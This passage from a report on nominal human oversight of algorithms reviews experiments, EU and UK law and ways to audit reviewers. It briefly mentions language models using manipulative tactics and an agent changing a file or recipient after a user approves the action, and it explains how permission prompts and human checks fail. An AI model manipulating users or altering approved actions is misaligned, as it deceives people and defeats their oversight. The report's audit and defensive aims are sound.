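| 5 points | 71% | 2.6 points |
| 10 points | 71% | 5.0 points |

A two-point adjustment is close to nominal. Someone who always adjusted in the right direction could reduce an average error of 17.5 points only to 15.5. Yet allowing it raised use of the model almost as much as allowing an adjustment five times as large. The experiment had no placebo control, so it can't show whether an adjustment with no effect would have raised use as much.

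The extra trust helped these participants because the model predicted better than they did. In the last round of a third experiment, people who relied on their own predictions were wrong by 24.5 points on average, compared with 18.2 for those who used the model's predictions unchanged, 17.9 for those who could adjust them by up to 10 points, and 20.3 for those who could adjust them freely. Participants chose among the methods they were offered, so these averages compare different kinds of people, but limiting adjustments seems to have prevented some bad ones.

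Adjusting the model also increased people's later trust in it. When they chose a method for the last round, 30% of those who had been free to adjust the model earlier chose to use it unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had not been. Part of this gap may be because the second group had made no predictions of their own, and so got no feedback on how badly they would have done.

Dietvorst and colleagues did not vary the model's accuracy, so these results do not show that people trust a good model more than a bad one. They suggest that people might refuse a much worse model even if they could adjust it. The effect also occurs when the predictions come from a person. In another of their experiments, permission to adjust those predictions raised the share of people who chose to use them from 21% to 41%, about the same increase as for an algorithm.

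### More confidence and slightly worse predictions

In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) used the same task with 292 people, mostly students in Zurich. Participants chose between a statistical model's predictions and another person's. The researchers told them, truthfully, that the two were equally accurate on average. One group had to accept the prediction they received, while the other could change it as much as they liked.

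People chose the model in 66% of cases when they had to accept its prediction, and 7 percentage points more often when they could change it. Being able to change the prediction also made people more confident in the final predictions, at 48 on a 100-point scale compared with 41. But their predictions were slightly worse, with an average error of 18.0 points instead of 17.4.

The participants' review was more than nominal, since they changed 63% of the predictions. But they were less likely to change the predictions with the largest errors. They changed 60% of those that were wrong by at least 26 points, compared with 64% of those with smaller errors, and they changed them by less. Sele and Chugunova conclude that the participants failed as an "emergency brake".

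That is a little harsh, because participants saw the same nine facts about each student as the model did and never learned whether a prediction had been right. A student who did far better than her background suggested would have looked like any other. A reviewer with information the model lacks might catch more of the large errors, though many real reviewers have none.

The two sets of experiments produced different results on accuracy because they offered participants different alternatives to the model. Dietvorst's participants could turn down the model and use their own worse predictions, so anything that made the model more attractive improved their accuracy. In Zurich, people who turned down the model received predictions that were just as good, so choosing it more often did not make them more accurate. If an office wants to know whether a human step improves decisions by encouraging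 people to use a machine, it should therefore ask what those people would use instead.

Control doesn't always increase trust. *Steering Recommendations and Visualising Its Impact* (2023) gave some adolescents on an e-learning platform a slider to get easier or harder exercises, and found no significant effect on any of its measures of trust. But when the adolescents explained their trust in the platform, those with the slider mentioned twice as often whether the exercises suited their level. The slider may have given them a better reason to trust or distrust the platform without changing how much they trusted it.

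### Fairness and the role people read about

People affected by a decision usually know the reviewer only from a description. In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) tested how much that description matters. They asked 223 people to read about a city that uses AI to find illegal holiday rentals. In one version, the AI's verdict alone triggered a warning letter to the owner. In the other, the AI flagged the property, and a civil servant evaluated its output and decided whether to send the letter.

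Participants rated the process about 1.25 points fairer on a seven-point scale when the civil servant decided. They also rated the decision-maker higher on ability, integrity and benevolence, although average benevolence was below the midpoint in both versions. Perceived ability and perceived integrity could each statistically account for the whole difference in fairness. The evidence for these explanations is weaker than for the main result, because the researchers randomly assigned the description but not people's opinions of the decision-maker.

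Two earlier studies, one by Wang and colleagues and one by Yurrita's own group, had found no significant difference in perceived fairness between an AI alone and an AI with a human supervisor. Yurrita and colleagues suggest that people care whether the human makes the decision or merely monitors it. The studies also measured opinions differently, so this explanation isn't certain. If it is right, people sensibly give less credit to a human who only monitors.

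Participants in the experiment could judge only the role they read about, because none of them saw a civil servant at work. A city whose civil servants sign every warning without reading it could publish the same description and would probably get the same fairness ratings.

According to In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, people may trust an AI more when a human is involved because they expect the human to catch errors, explain the decision, listen to objections or answer for what goes wrong. In the article's hypothetical example, hospital doctors review treatment plans from an AI called DocBot. If the doctors can't explain the plans or have no authority to change them, patients trust the hospital because of benefits it doesn't provide. An auditor can check each expectation separately, for example by asking a doctor to explain a few plans.

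### Green's argument against oversight requirements

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks that laws requiring human oversight can make matters worse. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents from around the world. His argument has four premises:

1. People can't reliably oversee algorithms.
2. Lawmakers and courts nevertheless treat human oversight as what makes a doubtful algorithm safe to use.
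3. They therefore allow algorithms that they should have improved or rejected.
4. When such an algorithm does harm, the blame goes to the person overseeing it instead of the agency leaders and vendors who chose and built it.

He concludes that the requirements give the public a false sense of security and legitimise flawed algorithms.

Much evidence shows that people oversee algorithms badly. Green cites a study in which London police judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges often override algorithms that recommend releasing a defendant before trial, and several studies found that these overrides made racial disparities worse. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) found that wrong advice from a supposed AI affected people's judgments of defendants.

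However, some people oversee algorithms well. Green himself mentions a child-welfare agency in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, whose staff overrode many of its algorithm's errors. Airport screeners also caught most of the real prohibited items in covert tests. So the premise holds for many arrangements but not all, and an agency can plant errors to find out whether it holds for its own.

Even poor oversight may be worth having if people would otherwise decide without the algorithm. Dietvorst and colleagues argue that people often make a good algorithm's forecasts worse by adjusting them, but that this loss may be smaller than the gain from getting people to use the algorithm at all. This argument doesn't apply to an agency whose algorithm is worse than its staff.

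Green claims that oversight legitimises doubtful algorithms, with *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis* as the main example. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider scores from COMPAS, a risk assessment program, when sentencing offenders. It required the scores to come with a written list of concerns about the program, and relied on judges to use their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score.

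Green argues that if the scores never change a sentence, courts have no reason to use them. If they do change sentences, the court's worries about errors and bias remain, because judges can't be counted on to correct them. He concludes that if the court would not have allowed COMPAS without human oversight, it had little evidence for allowing it with oversight.

The dilemma leaves out a middle case, in which scores improve some sentences and judges catch some of the bad scores. Whether that happens is an empirical question, and the court did not have good evidence that it does.

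It is also hard to know what officials would have done without the promise of oversight. Green infers from laws, rulings and public statements that this promise made them less critical, but they might have approved the same algorithms anyway. Researchers could test this by showing officials the same flawed system with and without a human check and asking whether they would approve it. The experiments on uptake and fairness suggest that the check would make approval more likely, but their participants weren't responsible for approving anything.

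The example for the last premise comes from Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the companies behind the system blamed the people who used it. Green agrees that the investigators should have been more thorough, but he points out that the department's leaders chose a technology known for low accuracy on Black faces, and that the vendors supplied it. He thinks oversight requirements would encourage this kind of blame even if the oversight worked.

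That is an objection to how agencies assign responsibility, which they could change without removing the human check. An agency can hold a reviewer responsible for ignoring an obvious error and its director responsible for buying a system that makes so many errors.

In-Mind adds that human involvement can help in ways other than catching errors, such as by making decisions easier to explain and contest. A caseworker who can't spot a wrong benefit calculation may still listen to a claimant who has spotted it. Green's evidence is mostly about the quality of decisions, so it doesn't rule out these other advantages. But the caseworker can help only if she has the power to reopen the case.

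Green wants agencies to justify each algorithm in writing, with evidence that any human oversight works, and to get public approval before using it. He doesn't want governments to drop human oversight and let algorithms decide alone, so his argument is strongest against oversight requirements that nobody has tested.

### Humanwashing

Companies also use human oversight to sell their systems. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, compare this to greenwashing, in which a company makes a product look better for the environment than it is. Their term "humanwashing" means using labels such as "human in the loop" to show a system in the best possible light without disclosing its drawbacks.

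The word "loop" may be part of the problem. In a robot, sensors send information to a controller, which sends instructions to the motors, and a human can join this circuit. A program that decides benefit claims usually has no such circuit. In everyday speech, someone who is "in the loop" receives information but usually doesn't have to act on it. The phrase "human in the loop" therefore sounds like a promise of control, but it could describe a manager who gets a copy of the weekly report.

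The label also implies that a human and an AI do better together than either would alone. Wilson and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone of more than 100 studies, which found that the combination did worse on average than the better of the two. It did worse in decision tasks but better in tasks that involved creating something. The combination also tended to do better than either alone when the human was at least as good as the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. A vendor that improves its AI may therefore make the human check less useful without changing its advertising.

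Wilson and colleagues suggest asking anyone who uses the phrase whether the human helps train the system or takes part in its decisions, what effect the human has, and what evidence supports this. If the human has no evident effect on decisions, they think the claim is probably humanwashing.

This test can be unfair to an attentive reviewer who has had nothing to refuse, but a vendor can answer the charge by showing how often the reviewer catches planted errors. The charge also suggests that the vendor intended to mislead, which is hard to prove, and some vendors no doubt believe their own claims. An auditor doesn't need to determine intent, because a false claim about a human check misleads customers even if the vendor believes it.

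Companies can also be frank about weak human checks, as Anthropic was when it published its testers' low catch rate.

### Harmless deception and safety controls

Some false impressions do little harm, or even help. In *Benevolent Deception in Human Computer Interaction*, Adar, Tan and Teevan (2013) use the term *benevolent deception* for deception that aims to benefit the user as well as the developer. They argue that researchers have focused on eliminating malicious deception and neglected the useful kind.

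Hsu and colleagues cite a 2013 survey in which 76% of respondents thought a placebo treatment was acceptable if the doctor was certain it would help, and about 21% thought placebos were never acceptable. They also describe a computer game whose players felt more immersed when it included power-ups that did nothing. Players who want to have fun might well approve of the trick if they knew about it.

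A reasonable test for a placebo setting is whether the user would approve of it, and most placebo settings on social media would probably fail. Hsu and colleagues think such settings are rarely ethical, because users have different goals and may depend on the settings to judge the news they read. Their own slider experiment also showed that the benefit is small. They make an exception for cases such as a user with an eating disorder who keeps asking for more dieting videos. A platform might ignore those requests because she would want it to protect her health.

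*Responsibility and the illusion of control*, a blog post by Utrecht University's Responsible Intelligent Systems project, extends the idea to cars. It describes a hypothetical car that quietly softens the driver's braking when she brakes too hard. A driver who still believed she was in control might feel safer, take fewer risks and keep enjoying the drive. But the post also asks what would happen if someone took the blame for an accident because she had pressed the "wrong" button, and whether the deceivers would come forward.

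Deception can even improve safety, at least in theory. Liu, Sun and Tian (2025), in *Should Benevolent Deception be Allowed in EHMI?*, modelled an automated car that meets a human driver turning left across its path. The car has an outside display that shows what it intends to do. It might deceive the driver by signalling that it will go first and then giving way, so that the two cars don't set off at the same time. Successful deception made the encounter safer in 40 of the 484 modelled cases (8.3%), and a virtual-reality driving experiment supported the result.

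But the display made encounters less efficient when participants had little trust in it. The deception works only while drivers believe the signal. A driver who has seen several of these cars give way after signaling that they would go first may turn in front of the next one, which may not stop.

A false belief is most dangerous when it leads someone to skip a precaution. A designer can check for this by asking what the user would do differently if she knew the truth. A pedestrian who learns that a walk button doesn't work will still wait for the light, but a factory worker who learns that an emergency stop doesn't work will keep away from the machine. If workers go near the machine ten times as often because they trust the stop, and each visit carries the same risk, a stop that doesn't work leads to ten times as many accidents as having no stop.

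Privacy settings can replace precautions in the same way. Hsu and colleagues describe a Facebook setting that offered to limit sharing to "Friends Only" but still shared data with the outside apps those friends used. A lawsuit and a $5 billion settlement followed. Users who relied on the setting may have posted things they would otherwise have kept private.

A nominal sign-off on a benefits decision is harder to defend as benevolent. Believing that a person checked her case may give the claimant some peace of mind, but it may also lead her not to appeal a wrong decision. The office saves the cost of both the check and the appeal.

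### After people find out

Little research has measured how trust changes when people learn that a control they used did nothing. The closest experiments involve other kinds of deception.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested an interface that exposes manipulative tactics in language models. Participants rated the AI's advice before and after a debriefing that disclosed the manipulation. Accuracy ratings fell after the debriefing by about one point among the 250 people in the control group and by 0.6 points among the 238 in the intervention group, whose ratings were already lower. The control group still rated the advice as more accurate afterwards (3.93 compared with 3.15) and was more willing to rely on it, so learning about the manipulation afterwards did not reduce trust to the level of people who had been warned earlier.

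A deception that people notice can damage trust even when they enjoy it. *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot* (2025) compared a robot that handed something over normally with one that played tricks during the handover. People noticed the deception and found the playful robot more enjoyable and slightly more competent, but they also rated it much less reliable and transparent and felt less safe with it.

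These results suggest that people who discover a placebo control will trust the system less, but they do not show how much less, for how long, or whether the placebo's benefits would disappear. Hsu and colleagues note that some placebos in medicine work even when patients know what they are taking.

Losing some trust after discovering that oversight was nominal can be justified. Claimants who learn that nobody has been reading their files should trust the office less if only 80% of its decisions are right. The danger is that they will trust it too little, or stop trusting controls that work. A worker who learned that one emergency stop didn't work may lose a second looking for another way out before she presses one that does.

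An office that finds a placebo control could measure how the news affects trust by asking staff, before and after telling them, how often they expect that control and several working ones to have an effect. If a delay would put nobody at risk, the office could tell a random half of the staff a week before the rest, to separate the effect of the news from other changes. Ideally, estimates for the placebo control would fall to zero and estimates for the others would stay close to their measured reliability.

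## What the law accepts as human involvement

A nominal sign-off can also be illegal. European data protection law treats decisions made by a machine alone differently from those a person makes with a machine's help, and a person's signature on a decision letter doesn't prove that they made the decision.

### Decisions based "solely" on automated processing

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions, such as refusing a loan, that are based "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may take such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented, according to Privacy Track's glossary entry *Automated Individual Decision-Making*. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human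 intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The organisation must also give them meaningful information about the logic the machine used.

Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't apply to decisions that a person actually makes, though the rest of the GDPR still does. The hypothetical benefits office therefore has a reason to keep a reviewer who signs everything, because if her signature counted as a human decision, the office could avoid Article 22 by having her spend a few seconds on each file.

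In guidelines revised in February 2018, the EU's data protection regulators said that an organisation can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by fabricating human involvement. The review must be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Their example of a failure is someone who routinely applies automatically generated profiles to people without any actual influence on the result.

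An auditor can check a reviewer's authority by refusing test items to see whether the refusals take effect, competence by planting errors, and attention to the data by looking at which fields the reviewer opened. The guidelines set no minimum for any of these, so there is no basis for passing a reviewer who catches 40% of errors and failing one who catches 30%. "Actual influence" also should not be read as requiring that a reviewer has overturned a recommendation, since a careful reviewer may never have seen a wrong one.

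Article 22 protects the people a decision is about, so a programmer who approves a command without reading it and loses his own files has no claim under it. Job applicants may have a claim if he lets the same agent reject them.

### The SCHUFA ruling

Sometimes one company runs the automated system and another employs the person who makes the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores how likely people are to pay what they owe. After a lender turned a woman down, she asked SCHUFA about the data behind her score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but treated the details, including how it weighted each piece of information, as a trade secret. It argued that it only informed its clients, who made the decisions themselves.

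In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, lenders refused almost all loan applications from people with low scores.

The Court wanted to avoid a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could not get an explanation of the score from anyone. The lender would not know how SCHUFA had calculated it, and SCHUFA would have no duty to explain the calculation because it would not have made a decision.

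Article 22 can therefore still apply when a loan officer issues the refusal. But the Court did not say how much reliance on the score counts as "strongly". A high refusal rate among people with low scores doesn't by itself prove strong reliance, because a careful officer would also refuse most of them if the scores were accurate. An auditor could give the loan officers invented applicants with low scores but plenty of evidence that they can repay. If the officers refuse nearly all of these too, they are drawing strongly on the score.

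### Uber and Ola drivers

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on drivers' lawsuits against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had deactivated the accounts of drivers it suspected of fraud. It said that its staff had reviewed the cases, which a lower court accepted in 2021 but the appeal court did not. The appeal court found that the human involvement was not much more than a purely symbolic act, and that Uber had told it too little about the reviewers, including their qualifications.

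A company that relies on human review may have to prove that the review was real. Uber could show that a review team existed, but the court wanted to know what the team contributed. The two Dutch courts disagreed about the same team, which also shows how much depends on the evidence a company produces.

In the Ola case, the court applied Article 22 to the fraud scores and earnings profiles that the company's software used to allocate rides. It ordered Ola to give drivers information about both.

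Uber's deactivations later led to a much larger case, in which the Dutch data protection authority fined the company €824.99 million in August 2026 for breaking Article 22 and the Article 13 duty to inform people, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a notice from the EDPB, the board of EU regulators. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights*, calls it the second-largest penalty ever under European privacy law.

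The authority had examined Uber's practices from 2018 to 2022, after complaints from 171 French drivers. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that Uber's systems could automatically suspend drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and that persistently low ratings could lead to permanent deactivation. The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said a human should have reviewed these decisions first.

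Xinhua reports that Uber had no "adequate" human review, while Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, reports that it had none at all. If there was none, the fine does little to show how much review would have been enough, and the Amsterdam ruling is the better guide for a company that has reviewers. Uber has appealed against the fine.

### The UK since February 2026

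The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D. Article 22A treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The UK has thus put into statute a test that EU regulators set out in guidelines. The UK's rules for police and other law enforcement bodies use the same words. Their section on *Automated individual decision-making* (2018) also requires anyone applying the test to consider how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person.

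The reform has changed the consequences of failing the test more than the test itself. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* reports that the ICO, the UK regulator, describes the reform as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge. Most organisations may now let a machine take a significant decision if they provide four safeguards. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) lists these as letting the person find out about the decision, put their side of the case, ask for a human to step in and challenge the result. Stricter conditions remain for sensitive data such as health records.

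A UK organisation therefore has less to lose by admitting that its reviewer is nominal, and the people it decides about may benefit. If the invented benefits office were British and said openly that its program decides, claimants would get all four safeguards. They would get none under these articles if the office called its signatures meaningful and nobody challenged that.

Huq points out that the safeguards stop applying once a human is meaningfully involved, however much the AI influenced the outcome, so there is a gap even when the reviewer is conscientious. He turns to the *Tameside* duty, named after a 1976 case about a council's school plans, which requires public decision-makers to take reasonable steps to obtain the information they need to decide. An official who signs a recommendation without finding out what it is based on might breach this duty. But the duty binds only public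 bodies, and courts give officials wide room to judge how much inquiry is enough.

The ICO published its draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), on 31 March. The law firm Hogan Lovells expected a final version in the summer, but the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising, still called the guidance "forthcoming" on 13 November. The ICO also plans a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions.

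Lawyers' summaries of the UK test agree on its main points. According to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, human involvement must be active and genuine, and the reviewer must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect* contrasts a reviewer who has discretion to alter a decision with one who rubber-stamps it. A reviewer who has that discretion can still rubber-stamp decisions, so an auditor can't rely on the job description.

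Many organisations seem to find the test hard to apply. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) mentions evidence that they implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently, which fits the regulator's findings about recruiters who barely looked at low-scoring candidates. The Act lets ministers specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement and what doesn't, so the test could become more precise or weaker.

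AI agents will make the legal test for human involvement even harder to apply. In October 2026 the ICO asked for evidence on how organisations control these agents, with a deadline of 20 November. *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?* (Heaton, 2026) quotes Richard Nevinson, an ICO director, as saying that agents' autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance".

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

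The GDPR protects the person affected by a decision, while the EU's AI Act regulates the system that helps to make it. The Act's strictest rules apply to *high-risk* systems, which include many used in recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits. These rules place duties on the *provider*, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and on the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it.

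Under Article 14, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, especially if the system gives recommendations;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
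- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system and keep any automatically generated logs they control for at least six months.

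These articles largely match the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight. The ability to override corresponds to causal power, and understanding the output corresponds to epistemic access. The item about automation bias is the weakest, because overseers can be aware of the bias and still defer to the system. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals followed a discriminatory AI even though the researchers had warned them about it. A provider could put a similar warning on every screen and claim to have made the overseers aware. The general requirement that oversight be effective is more useful to an auditor, since a reviewer who misses most planted errors is hard to call effective.

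Chiodo and colleagues criticise Article 22 and Article 14 for a simplistic view of human involvement. Neither clearly distinguishes a reviewer who can only accept or refuse the machine's answer from one who works through the case with the machine. But if an auditor finds that the reviewer is attentive and that refusals take effect, joint work with the machine may not be needed, so the omission matters less for simple decisions.

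McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody says how to provide the required oversight or who should do it. The EU AI Act does make the deployer responsible for choosing someone, but her case about the method is stronger. Companies that follow the EU's official technical standards can presume that they comply with the matching parts of the Act. By October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk AI had appeared, on quality management, and the rest were still in development, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service keeps up to date.

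### What applies in December 2026

The EU postponed the high-risk rules partly because the standards were missing. The rules were due to take effect in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date shortly before then.

| Rule | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Applies |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Apply since 5 February 2026, with final guidance still to come |
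| AI Act, Article 4, on staff's understanding of AI | Applies, but in a weaker form since 27 July 2026 |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26, for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26, for AI in regulated products | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |

The weaker version of Article 4 requires organisations to take measures that support their staff's understanding of AI. They no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of understanding, and the article states that they need not guarantee any particular level. A short training course on automation bias might therefore be enough to comply, even if reviewers still miss as many errors as before.

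Many existing systems will be exempt from the high-risk rules for longer. If a company puts a recruitment tool on the market before 2 December 2027, the rules will apply to it only after a significant change to its design. The exemption covers the type and model, so the company can keep selling unchanged copies after that date. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design stays the same. An auditor who wants to rely on Article 14 therefore needs to know when the first copy went on sale and what has changed since.

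The Omnibus also allows the Commission to limit Article 14 and other requirements for some regulated products if other EU law protects people at least as well. Machinery has moved out of the main high-risk regime, and the Commission must write equivalent safety requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028.

None of these delays affects the GDPR. A lender whose staff sign every refusal without reading it can't defend itself by pointing out that Article 14 of the AI Act doesn't apply yet. But in November 2025 the Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR in a separate bill, so an assessor should check the current text.

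### The EDPS and the presumption of automation

In its 2025 paper on human oversight, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) recommends presuming that a process is automated where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations. The organisation should then treat the system as if it operated on its own, and provide effective oversight.

The EDPS reasons that if someone accepts an answer mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automatic. It gives the example of a tool that police in Durham, England, adopted in 2017 to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision about custody or rehabilitation, but often followed the tool's recommendation. In Spain, an external audit found that police agreed with a domestic violence risk system in 95% of cases.

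This should be a presumption and not a conclusion, because careful officers would agree as often as the Spanish figure if the system were right 95% of the time. Under a presumption, the police would have to show that they catch the system's errors, which they are better placed to do than the people they assess.

The EDPS doesn't define heavy reliance, and its paper states that it offers no legal interpretation. The paper also says it isn't claiming that every recommendation system makes automated decisions. The idea of heavy reliance resembles the SCHUFA ruling, but unlike the ruling, the paper doesn't bind courts.

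The paper is more useful as a guide for audits. It recommends regular external audits that examine how much reviewers depend on the system, whether they see its answer before forming their own, whether the interface and the time available let them intervene, and whether their employer welcomes disagreement. Robodebt, an Australian scheme that sent debt notices to welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019, shows why the employer's attitude matters. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many processed them without a proper review, partly because their targets rewarded issuing more of them. According to the EDPS, the staff in theory had the power and understanding to override the system, so an audit of the software alone would have missed the main problem.

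The EDPS also warns against relying on later checks of a sample of decisions. By the time a reviewer finds an error, the harm may already have happened. Sampling can help an organisation measure how reliable its system is, but people whose cases aren't sampled get no human review.

It also describes a proposal by the legal scholar Johann Laux to design oversight on the assumption that overseers may fail. Organisations would have to disclose whether their human oversight is genuine or symbolic, and publish test results. Few would admit that their reviewers are symbolic, so the test results would be more valuable than the disclosures.

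### Doubts among financial regulators

Some financial regulators doubt that people can check everything an AI agent does. In her June 2026 speech *Agents of change*, Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden warned that AI could test financial stability. The law firm Burges Salmon quotes her as saying that a human in the loop for every agent action is unlikely to be realistic, and that "more sophisticated governance and accountability frameworks may be needed". FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach* adds that she expects agents to change areas such as payments and trading.

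A month earlier, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) had reported similar doubts among executives at the Bank and at the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally. The executives suggested that keeping someone accountable overall matters more.

People in the industry had told the Bank much the same. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) records the view that AI agents cast doubt on the idea of a human in the loop, and its *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record that members thought the idea might become increasingly strained. These are participants' opinions, not the Bank's policy, and firms that want to use agents have an interest in lighter checks.

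The evidence on permission prompts supports the officials' doubts. People who face hundreds of requests approve most of the dangerous ones, and a bank's agents could produce far more requests than that. But holding someone accountable doesn't stop a wrong payment either. It helps if the accountable manager has the power to limit what the agents can do and must show how often the bank's safeguards catch planted errors. Without that power, she is a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for failures she had little control over.

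The officials were also talking about agents' actions in general, not Article 22. A speech can't change that law, so a bank that lets an agent refuse loans to people in the EU still needs a real human decision or one of the three exceptions.

### Evidence to ask for

The EU and UK versions of the GDPR both require an organisation to be able to show that it complies. An organisation that says a person takes its decisions therefore needs evidence of this, but the law seldom specifies what kind. The tests that would most clearly reveal a nominal sign-off are still voluntary, so an assessor should ask for them even if the organisation has produced everything the law requires.

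| Evidence | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| The legal basis for each kind of solely automated decision | Required |
| A working way for people to reach a human and contest a solely automated decision | Required in the UK, and in the EU if the decision rests on a contract or consent |
| A data protection impact assessment | Required if an organisation systematically and extensively evaluates people by machine and bases significant decisions on the results, even if a person has the last word |
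| A description, in that assessment, of what the reviewer does and at what stage | Good practice, which the EU regulators' guidelines recommend |
| Proof that the reviewer can change the decision, is competent to do so and considers the relevant data | Required in substance if the organisation denies that its decisions are solely automated, but it can choose the form of proof |
| Measures to improve staff's understanding of AI | Required in the EU |
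| The provider's instructions for human oversight, the overseers' training and authority, and six months of logs | Required for high-risk AI only from December 2027 or August 2028, with exemptions for older systems |
| A log of overrides with reasons, split by score and by reviewer | Good practice |
| Results of test refusals, stop drills and planted errors, including mystery shopping | Good practice |
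| Published results of tests of the human check | Good practice, in line with the proposal that the EDPS describes |

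## Repairing, replacing or removing a nominal control

An organisation whose control has failed a test can reconnect it, give the reviewer what she is missing, move the decision elsewhere, or remove the control and say so. The right choice depends mostly on why the control failed.

| Remedy | When it makes sense | Main drawback | How to retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnect the control | The reviewer's answer has no effect | She may still approve without reading | Refuse test items again and check what happens to them |
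| Give the reviewer what is missing | Refusals work, and a person with more time, information or authority could find the errors | It takes staff time | Plant new errors of the same kinds |
| Move the decision elsewhere | Another person or an automatic check would catch more | Everyone now depends on whatever takes over | Give the old and new checks the same planted errors |
| Remove the control and say so | It adds nothing to the other safeguards, and fixing it would cost too much | The law may require it, and any deterrent effect disappears | Compare error rates before and after, and ask people who they think decides |

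The office should wait a few weeks after the change before retesting, because almost any change makes people more careful for a while. If reviewers caught 20% of planted errors before a repair and the office hopes for 50% afterward, each test needs about 39 planted errors to have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement. The retest should also count refusals of correct items, as the first test did.

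### Reconnecting a control

Reconnecting a control can be as simple as changing one setting, and it immediately gives careful reviewers some influence. It doesn't make careless reviewers more careful, so the office should afterwards both refuse test items to check that the control works and plant errors to check that reviewers catch them.

An approval also has to apply only to the action the person saw. If a user approves sending a file to an accountant, an agent could still change the file or the address before sending it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) recommends showing the exact tool, file and recipient as the software recorded them, not as the agent describes them, and repeating the check if any of them changes after the review. An auditor can test this by approving a harmless item, altering it before it runs, and seeing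 whether the system asks again.

### Fewer and riskier requests

Suppose a reviewer has 60 minutes a day for 400 requests, or nine seconds each. If an automatic filter sends her only the 20 it rates as riskiest, she has three minutes for each. The other 380 go ahead without her review, including any risky ones the filter rated too low.

Suppose also that ten of the 400 requests are dangerous, and that she catches 20% of the dangerous ones if she spends nine seconds on each request and 80% if she spends three minutes.

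| Share of dangerous requests the filter misses | Dangerous requests she never sees | Dangerous requests she sees but approves | Total that go ahead each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 10% | 1 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 50% | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| 75% | 7.5 | 0.5 | 8 |
| 90% | 9 | 0.2 | 9.2 |

The filter helps only if it misses less than 75% of the dangerous requests. In general, the limit is 1 minus the ratio of her catch rate without the filter to her catch rate with it. If the filter misses 10%, then 11 of the 20 requests it sends her are false alarms, which take up 33 of her 60 minutes. To measure the filter's miss rate, the tester has to plant dangerous requests among all 400, not just among the 20 that reach the reviewer.

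She should also measure the 80%, because people don't always use extra time well. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people overseeing AI agents ran tests and inspected outputs, but did not produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about as confident on tasks where they often missed the defect as on tasks where they found it.

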